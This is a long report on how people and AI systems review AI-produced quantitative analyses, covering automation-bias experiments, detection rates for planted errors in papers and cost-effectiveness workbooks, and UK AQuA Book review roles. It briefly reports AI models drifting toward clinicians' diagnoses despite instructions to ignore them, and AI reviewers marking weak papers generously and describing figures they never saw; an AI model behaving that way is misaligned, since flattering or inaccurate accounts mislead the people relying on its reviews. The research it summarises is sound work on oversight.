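Participants in this experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 on tables with a right one, which suggests that errors did not make them look more closely. Most checks of an AI-produced analysis take far longer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. If so, reviewers will be most inclined to trust the parts of an analysis that are slowest to check, such as inputs from long technical reports.

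### Long runs of correct output

Reviewers who find nothing wrong week after week may start to check less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

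The experiment shows that wrong suggestions have a large effect, even on experts, but it cannot show how much the opening run contributed because every radiologist saw it. Beck and colleagues varied the opening at random, showing half of their participants three correct figures first and the other half three wrong ones. This did not change how people judged the next seven. Three figures may be too few to build or destroy trust, so the effect of months of correct output remains uncertain.

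A run of good results is also weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a reviewer has checked 20 analyses and found no material errors. If the true error rate were 14%, the chance of 20 correct analyses in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The run therefore makes an error rate much above 14% unlikely, but is compatible with a rate of 5% or 10%. This assumes the reviewer would have found every error. If the reviewer finds only half, the limit is about 28%.

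### Shared responsibility

An analysis often passes through several hands, and each person may rely on the others to have checked it. Suppose one careful reviewer finds 60% of material errors. Two such reviewers working independently would find 84%, because both would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if each checks less carefully because the other will also look, and so finds only 35%, together they would find 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer alone. An AI checker can have the same effect if people skip their own checks because it approved the analysis.

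Someone who only has to confirm an AI system's result can also come to see the system as the real decision-maker. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to rate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. They see its rating first, then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

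The 3.2% does not prove that officials stopped thinking, because a high-risk rating can be useful even if most people who receive it do not reoffend, as long as they reoffend more often than others. But officials do not see the 18% when they use the system, so they lack a fact they need to judge how much weight to give the rating. None of these studies separates the effect of shared responsibility from the effects of anchoring and effort, so shared responsibility is the least well-tested of the five explanations.

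### Trained physicians with wrong advice

Training reviewers is one possible remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial tested diagnosis, not quantitative analysis.

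Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

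Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which their first-choice diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Since only half the cases contained errors and some physicians did not look at the advice, the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the average.

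Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may also do worse, but nobody would call that automation bias. To show that people trust machines too much, researchers would have to give all participants the same wrong advice and tell only half that it came from an AI system.

The trial also compared physicians given AI advice containing errors with physicians given error-free AI advice, so the 14-point difference measures how much the errors lowered performance. It does not show that physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it.

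Some evidence suggests that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the participants' baseline, while correct ones improved it greatly. This does not show whether the effect depends on the advice coming from AI. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, reports that physicians are more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones, which could be true of suggestions from any source.

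Which remedy an official should choose depends on why reviewers accept wrong results. If they simply trust machines too much, teaching them about AI's weaknesses might be enough. But if any wrong number can mislead a reader who has nothing to compare it with, reviewers need an independent estimate or access to the source.

### Stating how reliable the answer is

AI systems could help reviewers by indicating which results are doubtful. When Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of a language model's answers, people had less confidence in those that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most participants lacked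 the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

Qazi's group designed a second trial to test a similar remedy on physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, start date January 2026, planned enrolment 50) combines two nudges. One gives physicians a general figure for the AI system's accuracy, and the other uses colours to show how confident they should be in its advice on each case. The registration reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the nudges work.

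Telling reviewers how accurate a system is overall could make them either disregard its results or accept them without checking. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's predictions and were told it was right 68% of the time. Participants seldom changed their minds. If they had been told 98%, they might have followed the program without checking.

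Signals for individual results have a different weakness. They help only if the system's confidence is low where it is wrong. In the worked example, nothing in the calculation after the typing error would make the system less confident. A reviewer who saw a green mark next to £24,000 would have even less reason to open the survey.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Researchers from MIT and the consultancy Accenture tested coloured highlighting on text, not quantitative analysis. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 research professionals at Accenture had 70 hours to write two executive summaries from ChatGPT output. The output had different amounts of highlighting, which marked passages as correct, possibly wrong or incomplete.

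Too much highlighting slowed people down. According to MIT Sloan, a moderate version with two kinds of highlighting gave the best balance between accuracy and time. Marking omissions seems especially useful, since the business users in Virk and Liu's study often overlooked what an analysis had left out.

Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT, who worked on the experiment, says that people fixate on an AI system's answers even when they know errors are likely, and that they overestimate their ability to find flaws (*Want Better GenAI Results?*, MIT Sloan Management Review). This is consistent with the business-user study, where the warnings failed. Unlike a general warning, a highlight shows the reader where to look.

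The benefit depends on highlighting the right passages. If software marks five doubtful inputs in a workbook but misses the quality weight, the reviewer may check the five and assume the rest are sound. The experiment does not show whether people keep responding to highlights after months of use. Accenture, which took part in the research, has an interest in the result because it is applying the idea in its own AI tools.

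### Setting out the steps

Virk and Liu tried changing how the account of an analysis looks. They gave 18 more professionals accounts divided into clearly separated steps. For half of each person's tasks, the account also listed two alternatives to each step, such as a different measure of forecasting error.

Dividing the account of the AI's analysis into separate steps helped people notice a simple flaw. Eight of nine participants who read the steps saw that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs. When the account also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra technical detail distracted them. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, even though the alternatives did not point directly to those flaws.

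With nine people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. Separate steps are still worth adopting because they take little effort and also let a reviewer compare the account with the analysis plan line by line. Lists of alternatives are riskier. Some participants found them too technical, and one marketing manager wanted summary points and more visual reports instead. A summary is easier to read but leaves out details that might help a reviewer find the error.

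### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments with invented criminal cases. In the first, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Half of them saw an AI assessment before judging and half afterwards. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging.

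A trial of diagnosis seems to suggest the opposite. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US clinicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them. In both groups, the system could then show where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

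| Who worked on the cases | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

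The two results are compatible because Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and the AI was usually right. Anchoring on the AI's answer improves the score when that answer is good. Suppose that seeing the answer first raises the score by 3 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 when the AI is wrong. Seeing it first then gives a better average score as long as the AI is wrong in fewer than 13% of cases. But a reviewer's job is to find the cases in which the AI is wrong, so making a judgment before seeing its answer suits review better, even if it lowers the average score slightly.

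The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore leave any expected result out of the prompt, because the model may agree with it.

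In a cost-effectiveness analysis, stating the expected result, the first of the nine checks, also protects against anchoring. It does not catch the mistyped weight, because £24,000 falls within the expected range. To catch an error of that size, the reviewer has to write down the quality weight from the survey before looking at the workbook.

### Rejecting correct output

Reviewers can also trust an AI system too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 US physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the language model had a median score of 76%, hardly more than the 74% of those without it. The language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

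The physicians therefore had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing from them. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may not have known how to ask, as the researchers proposed at the time. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and found a clear gain when the system presented the physician's reasoning and its own together. They credit the design, but their participants also had more experience with AI: only 8% had never used such tools, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

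More scepticism is not always better. In the emissions experiment, the people who caught the most AI errors also rejected the most correct figures. Beck and colleagues note that people often turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than people. A health department that rejects a sound analysis may delay a cost-effective treatment, and nobody is likely to notice because no wrong number appears.

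Rejecting AI output without good reason does more harm as AI systems improve. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, choice of tests and treatment recommendations among the tasks in which language models reportedly outperform physicians. People should still check the output. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they had seen the AI's second opinion, but fell in 8%.

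An organisation can guard against both unsupported approvals and unsupported rejections by requiring the same evidence for each. Whatever they think of AI, reviewers would have to open the survey and cite a page that supports 0.75 to accept that figure, or the page that gives 0.50 to reject it as too high.

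## How many errors people and AI reviewers find

Reviewers who open every source and don't overtrust AI still miss errors. To measure how many, researchers insert known mistakes into an analysis and calculate the detection rate, which is the share of these planted errors that a reviewer finds. A reviewer could reach 100% by objecting to every line, so precision, the share of reported errors that are real, also matters.

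### Spreadsheets and journal articles before AI

Many cost-effectiveness analyses are still spreadsheets, which people were checking for each other long before language models existed. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people looked for errors in spreadsheets. On average, they found 60% of the errors. People inspecting software code alone found only 20% to 40% of errors, which is why software companies inspect code in teams.

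Detection rates vary widely around the average, depending on the error. In one of the experiments, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Half of the errors had a detection rate below 40%, three had a rate below 10%, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, people with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but found no more errors than those with less.

A detection rate of 60% leaves little chance of a clean result when an analysis contains several errors. Suppose a workbook has five material errors and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is:

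0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

The reviewer would miss at least one material error in 92% of such workbooks. The reviewer would need a detection rate of 87% to have an even chance of finding all five.

A workbook can easily contain several errors. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko cites, people who built spreadsheets made a mistake in 3.9% of cells on average. At that rate, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.961²⁵). Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in actual use found errors in 94% of them.

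Journal reviewers missed most of the major errors planted in three test articles. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the articles to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each article contained nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first article, or 29%. Some of them then received training, in person or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. The averages for the second and third articles were 2.71 and 3.0.

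The error journal reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not assigned to the two arms of a trial purely by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who wanted to reject an article had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Many reviewers who gave favourable verdicts had therefore missed a basic flaw. The reviewers had only a manuscript, while spreadsheet inspectors can see every formula, so the two groups' detection rates do not show that journal reviewers are less careful.

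Missing information is especially hard to notice. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A checklist of what an article should contain seems to help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained with a checklist tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

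### Teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people check published quantitative research. At seven events between February and November 2024, they randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams, usually of three, and assigned each team one of three ways of working. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

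Each team received a study from economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results by changing little more than file paths, so reproduction was possible for every team.

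An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable. This standard is looser than the one for a material error, since a major error might not alter the conclusion.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
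| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. After adjustment for team size, skills and event, the difference was 1.02 major errors (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the measured times did not show a speedup.

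In this experiment, access to ChatGPT reduced the number of major errors that teams found, but the results don't show why. Over-reliance on ChatGPT could be the reason. If it were, the teams that used ChatGPT most should have found the fewest major errors. Those teams tended to find more than the teams that used it less, although that difference could also be due to chance.

The organisers knew from earlier work that some of the studies contained coding errors. On average, a team missed 85% of these known errors. Combining that average with the adjusted differences between the groups gives a miss rate of roughly 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams (people working with ChatGPT) and 93% for AI-led teams. The four-point gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be chance.

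Nearly all the human-only teams nevertheless reproduced the published results. When an independent team reruns an analysis and gets the same numbers, officials therefore can't assume that the team would have found errors in the analysis.

False alarms were less of a problem. The average team reported 1.9 real errors and 0.68 false ones, so about 74% of the reported errors were real. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many false errors they reported.

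The results for AI-led teams are weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, after an hour of training, and could not look at the material when ChatGPT got stuck. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound. The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is more useful because it concerns how people work with a tool, but a better tool could change that result too. Nobody was paid for finding errors, and every participant became a co-author regardless of performance, so some teams may have stopped early. The experiment covered only 12 studies, which the organisers did not choose at random.

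### Reproduction by newer agents

Agents that run programs can now do much of what the AI-led teams struggled with. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether two of them, Claude Code and Codex, could reproduce 221 results from 54 papers using the original data and code. According to K-Dense's *Reproduction, not generation*, a company blog post, Claude Code reproduced 78%. The researchers removed identifying details so that the agents could not rely on having seen the papers before. But they included only results that people could reproduce with the same files, and they acknowledge that this probably makes the agents look better than they would with the incomplete files that researchers often leave behind.

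An AI system can apply this kind of check to far more studies than people could. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the published data and code of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. For 3,460 of the articles (78%), the model flagged discrepancies between the recalculated and published results in the article or its appendices. A discrepancy in an appendix need not affect any conclusion, so this does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

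But an agent that reruns the original code repeats its mistakes, just as a person does. The number of planted errors an AI system finds is the more useful measure for a reviewer.

### AI reviewers and planted errors in research papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors, ranging from faulty statistics to unjustified claims about cause, in each of ten psychology papers. Between March and June 2026, Litvak gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting found the most errors, 71 of the 100. Refine.ink found 57, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, and Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. All the systems together found 93.

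These rates depend heavily on the errors that Litvak chose. In the first version of the test, the language models found the errors so easily that the results did not distinguish between the models. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, often by deleting text instead of changing it. Another language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. However, a similar experiment by another group, on papers from eight scientific fields, gave almost the same result, with its best set-up finding 71.6% of the planted errors.

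All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without that statement, readers cannot rule out selective reporting. The junior researchers had a list of everything a report must contain. A reviewer could give the language model such a list too, although Litvak did not test this.

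The wording of the request affects how many errors a language model finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in computer science papers and gave them to two older language models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12% of the errors. When also asked to check the claims against the results, tables and figures, they found 22%. Finding most of these errors required no outside knowledge. For example, one abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times, while the results section gave 2.25.

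The two language models also marked generously, giving at least 7 out of 10 to the weakest papers, which human reviewers had given an average of 3.4. Half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described those figures anyway. Newer systems find many more errors, but an official should still ask an AI reviewer for specific errors and their locations rather than an overall verdict.

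Checking data against a source was once especially difficult for language models. In autumn 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare extracted data, mostly text rather than numbers, with the ten documents it came from (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, 2025). Claude found only two of the 39 deliberate errors, even though some columns had been swapped. Language models have improved greatly since then, but they still have trouble with inputs that look plausible.

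### Planted errors in cost-effectiveness workbooks

Several consultancies and a drug company tested AI on cost-effectiveness workbooks in 2026. In *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?*, Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues compared three kinds of reviewer on two workbooks, one for a rare disease and one for womb cancer. The workbooks had about 270,000 cells in total, and the researchers planted 20 errors in each workbook.

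Two senior health economists reviewed the workbooks separately and then reconciled their findings, with a limit of five hours. The second reviewer, an unnamed general language model, could read the workbooks but not recalculate them. The third was an AI agent that the researchers' own firm had built for the purpose. A panel judged whether each reported problem was real, without knowing which reviewer had raised it.

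| Reviewer | Errors found, of 40 | Logic errors that require recalculation, of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent | 38 | 9 | 85% |
| Two health economists | 22 | 5 | not given |
| General language model | 18 | 2 | 31% |

The time limit probably accounts for much of the gap between the economists and the agent. In an earlier test, *AI Agent for Automated Quality Check of MS Excel Based Cost-Effectiveness Models*, the same firm reported that human review found 80% of planted errors. The agent in that test needed up to two hours per workbook, which the firm called a saving of more than 90%, so the manual review must have taken about 20 hours. The comparison is loose because the workbooks and errors may have differed. Srivastava and colleagues also attribute the economists' result to limited time rather than lack of skill, and argue that reviewers in practice work under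 similar pressure.

The gap between the agent and the general language model probably has a different cause. The agent could change an input, recalculate the workbook and see whether the result changed as it should. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) similarly reports that AI agents reviewing each other's research in a twelve-week experiment were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Before relying on an AI review, an official should therefore ask whether the system ran the analysis or only read it.

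*Why Are HTA Reviewers Still Hunting for Coding Errors?* reports a third test by the firm, using one workbook and simulated reviewers, in which the agent found 39 of 40 errors with a precision of 94%. All three reports come from the firm that built the agent, and the researchers presumably knew what kinds of error it looks for when they planted the errors. An outside group that planted its own errors might find a lower detection rate.

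In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model, with plain instructions and no special tools. They made 72 copies of a cancer workbook, each with a different error, and had Claude review each copy three times. Claude found 58 of the 72 errors (81%) in at least two of the three reviews.

For all 14 errors that Claude missed by this measure, the altered cell contained a valid formula that returned a believable number. Some of the numbers were wrong only by comparison with an outside source, such as the quality weight of 0.75 in place of 0.50, which Claude had no survey to check against. Others had the wrong unit or label. Ribes and colleagues expect that giving Claude the source documents would narrow the gap.

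When all 72 errors were put into a single workbook, Claude's detection rate fell to 46%. This is close to the 45% that the general language model found in the timed comparison, where each workbook held 20 errors. The two tests differ in other ways, but both suggest that a language model finds a smaller share of the errors when a workbook contains more of them. A reviewer should therefore correct the errors that an AI check reports and then run the check again, since many may remain even if the first list was short.

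In *Automated Technical Verification of Health Economic Models Using a Generative-AI Agent*, Pandey, Kaur and Singh of the consultancy Pharmacoevidence planted 120 errors in 25 quantitative models. Their agent found 88% of the errors, including 91% of those in Excel workbooks and 84% of those in R or Python scripts. It took nine minutes on average, compared with 6.2 hours for an expert. It most often missed errors that take judgement about the disease to spot, such as an unsuitable assumption about how long patients live after the trial data end.

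Planted errors may differ from the ones analysts make by accident. In *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, Verhoek, Serip and Zhang compared AI and human reviews of four workbooks without planting any errors. Their AI agent, which runs on Claude, follows two checklists, one of them TECH-VER. It raised every major and moderate problem that the human reviewers raised, and some they missed, for $1 to $15 per workbook. All three researchers work for AstraZeneca, which submits such workbooks to bodies like NICE.

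An AI reviewer's agreement with human reviewers does not measure how many errors remain. If people found 60% of the errors in a workbook, an AI reviewer that found all the same errors would have found at least 60%. Its additional findings could raise that rate, but nobody knows how many errors both the people and the AI missed.

In *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model*, AI built a workbook on liver disease and checked it. The workbook gave $10,228 per QALY, about a quarter of the $42,200 to $44,138 in a published study. The report attributes the gap mainly to different drug prices. That may be correct, but a reviewer would have to enter the published study's prices in the workbook to see whether the gap closes. The report calls the one-hour check successful, but the workbook had no planted errors to test how many the check would catch.

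### The cost of false alarms

A person has to examine every error that an AI reviewer reports, including the false ones. In the timed comparison, the general language model made 18 correct findings with a precision of 31%, so it reported about 58 errors, 40 of them false. The purpose-built agent made 38 correct findings with a precision of 85%, so it reported about 45 errors, seven of them false. If each report takes 15 minutes to examine, checking the false ones takes ten hours for the general language model and less than two for the agent.

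Some studies report specificity instead of precision. Specificity is the share of correct items that a reviewer does not flag, and a reviewer with high specificity can still raise many false alarms. Pandey and colleagues report a specificity of 96%. Suppose an agent with this specificity and an 88% detection rate checks 500 parts of a workbook, five of which are wrong. It would find four or five of the errors but also flag about 20 of the 495 correct parts. Its precision would be about 18%, because correct parts far outnumber wrong ones.

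Litvak reported a 71% detection rate but did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had flaws of their own. But if each comment took ten minutes to check, a reviewer would need more than eight hours per paper.

Most real problems that AI reviewers report are also minor. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) cites an exercise in which *The Economist* and the company behind Refine.ink checked 100 articles that five leading economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models reviewed the articles, and a person looked over them for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per article, but only one article in ten had a grave error. An official who receives such a list needs the AI system to rank the problems by their effect on the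 result, and must then check the ranking.

The same article reports that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents. *The Economist* warns against comparing the two exercises directly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that AI-written papers contain more serious errors than articles in leading journals. This is unsurprising, since the journal articles had already passed human review.

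### AI and human reviews of the same papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of reviewers' criticisms, rather than whether reviewers find planted errors. The researchers collected the original human reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI systems reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and any code the authors had submitted. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms.

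They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
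| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers limited the AI systems to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers wrote almost nine on average. Kim and colleagues think this limit made the test stricter for AI, but it could also have helped the AI systems by leading them to leave out trivial points. The researchers also told the AI systems, but not the human reviewers, to support each point with quotations.

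The scientists found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Three caused most of the false criticisms: the AI systems did not know the conventions of a narrow field, lost track of information spread over several files, and exaggerated minor problems. For example, an AI reviewer that did not know the conventions of cost-effectiveness analysis could object to a discount rate of 3.5% that the guidance requires.

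About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers had made. The study could not measure either group's detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained.

### What a second reviewer adds

The benefit of having both a person and an AI system review an analysis depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose the person misses 40% of errors and the AI system misses 30%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 12% (0.4 × 0.3) and find 88%. But if the person misses every error that the AI system misses, together they miss 30%, the same as the AI system alone. In a workbook with five material errors, the chance of finding all five is 53% in the first case (0.88⁵) and 17% in the second (0.7⁵).

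Human reviewers often miss the same errors. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students looked for eight errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, the groups would have found 95% (1 − 0.37³), but they found 83%. The groups found no new errors while working together, so the whole gain came from pooling what members had already found alone.

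Differences in how hard the errors are to find can explain the shortfall. Suppose each student had a 96% chance of finding each of four easy errors and a 30% chance of finding each of four hard ones. Each student would then find 63% of the errors on average. Three students together would almost certainly find all the easy errors but only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall. Additional reviewers of the same kind mostly find the easy errors again.

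Repeated runs of one language model overlap even more. In the study by Ribes and colleagues, Claude missed about 20% of the single errors in each round. If the rounds had been independent, Claude would have missed less than 1% of the errors in all three, but it missed 11%. Litvak also ran the language models three times, and the repeat runs found no further errors.

The misses of different AI systems overlap less, but they are still not independent. If they had been independent in Litvak's test, the systems would almost certainly have found all 100 errors between them, but they missed seven. In the *Nature* study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of comparisons, two human reviewers in 3%, and a person and an AI system in about 5%. This suggests that a person adds more to an AI review than a second AI system would. It does not prove that a person's misses are independent of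 an AI system's, because two reviewers can raise different points and still overlook the same serious error.

The arithmetic also assumes that each reviewer does a full check separately. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the AI-assisted teams worked with ChatGPT from the start and found fewer major errors than people alone. Srivastava and colleagues recommend that an agent check first and a senior economist then judge its findings, but they give no detection rate for the pair. An economist who only judges the agent's findings can remove false alarms but cannot catch errors the agent missed.

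A person can add more by concentrating on errors that an AI checker is likely to miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI finds 95% of faulty formulas but only 30% of wrong inputs, and that a person who divides their time between the two finds 60% of each. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2% of the faulty formulas and 28% of the wrong inputs. If the person instead spends all their time comparing inputs with their sources and finds 85% of the wrong ones, the pair misses 5% of the faulty formulas and about 10% of the wrong inputs. With equal numbers of both kinds of error, the share missed falls from 15% to about 8%, and the pair is much more likely to find the mistyped quality weight.

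## Who reviews, who signs off and what the rules require

Someone must be assigned to trace the inputs to find the mistyped quality weight, and someone must be able to hold the report back once it is found. In the UK government, the AQuA Book assigns these responsibilities. The Government Analysis Function revised the 2015 edition in 2025, partly to cover AI. The book is guidance and not law, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that people must either follow or justify not following.

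### The four roles in the AQuA Book

Suppose a health department is deciding whether to fund the treatment from the worked example, and someone has a language model build the workbook. The AQuA Book divides responsibility among four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose.
- The analyst designs the analysis, carries it out and tests it.
- The assurer reviews those tests, adds others where needed and reports errors to the analyst.
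- The approver examines the work of the analyst and the assurer and decides whether to sign it off.

A team can fill a role, but one person is accountable for it. In quick or simple work, one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

Every role needs an accountable person, so the analyst must be whoever instructed the language model. An official who asks the model for a workbook and then checks it carefully is an analyst testing their own work, and someone else still has to assure it. If the department treated the model as the analyst and the official as the assurer, nobody independent would review the official's instructions, which may contain a mistake.

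If a small department has no suitable assurer, the Government Analysis Function suggests borrowing one from another department or paying for an outside review, for example from the Government Actuary's Department. HMRC, the tax authority, has a small team that independently reviews a sample of the organisation's analyses.

### What each role must see and be able to refuse

The AQuA Book describes these duties for analysis in general. The table applies them to a workbook that a language model built.

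| Role | Needs to see | Needs to be able to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The question the language model received and the limits of its answer | A result that answers a different question |
| Analyst | Every prompt, source, run and version | Any input or formula they cannot explain |
| Assurer | The working files, the source documents and the analyst's tests | To confirm that the work is sound |
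| Approver | The assurer's findings and a list of what nobody checked | To release the analysis, even at a deadline |

The assurer has the least power to stop an analysis. An assurer who finds 0.50 in the survey can report the error and decline to confirm the work, but only the approver can withhold sign-off. The book allows the analyst to pass the assurer's conclusions to the approver. A department would do better to have the assurer report directly to the approver, because an analyst under pressure may soften the conclusions.

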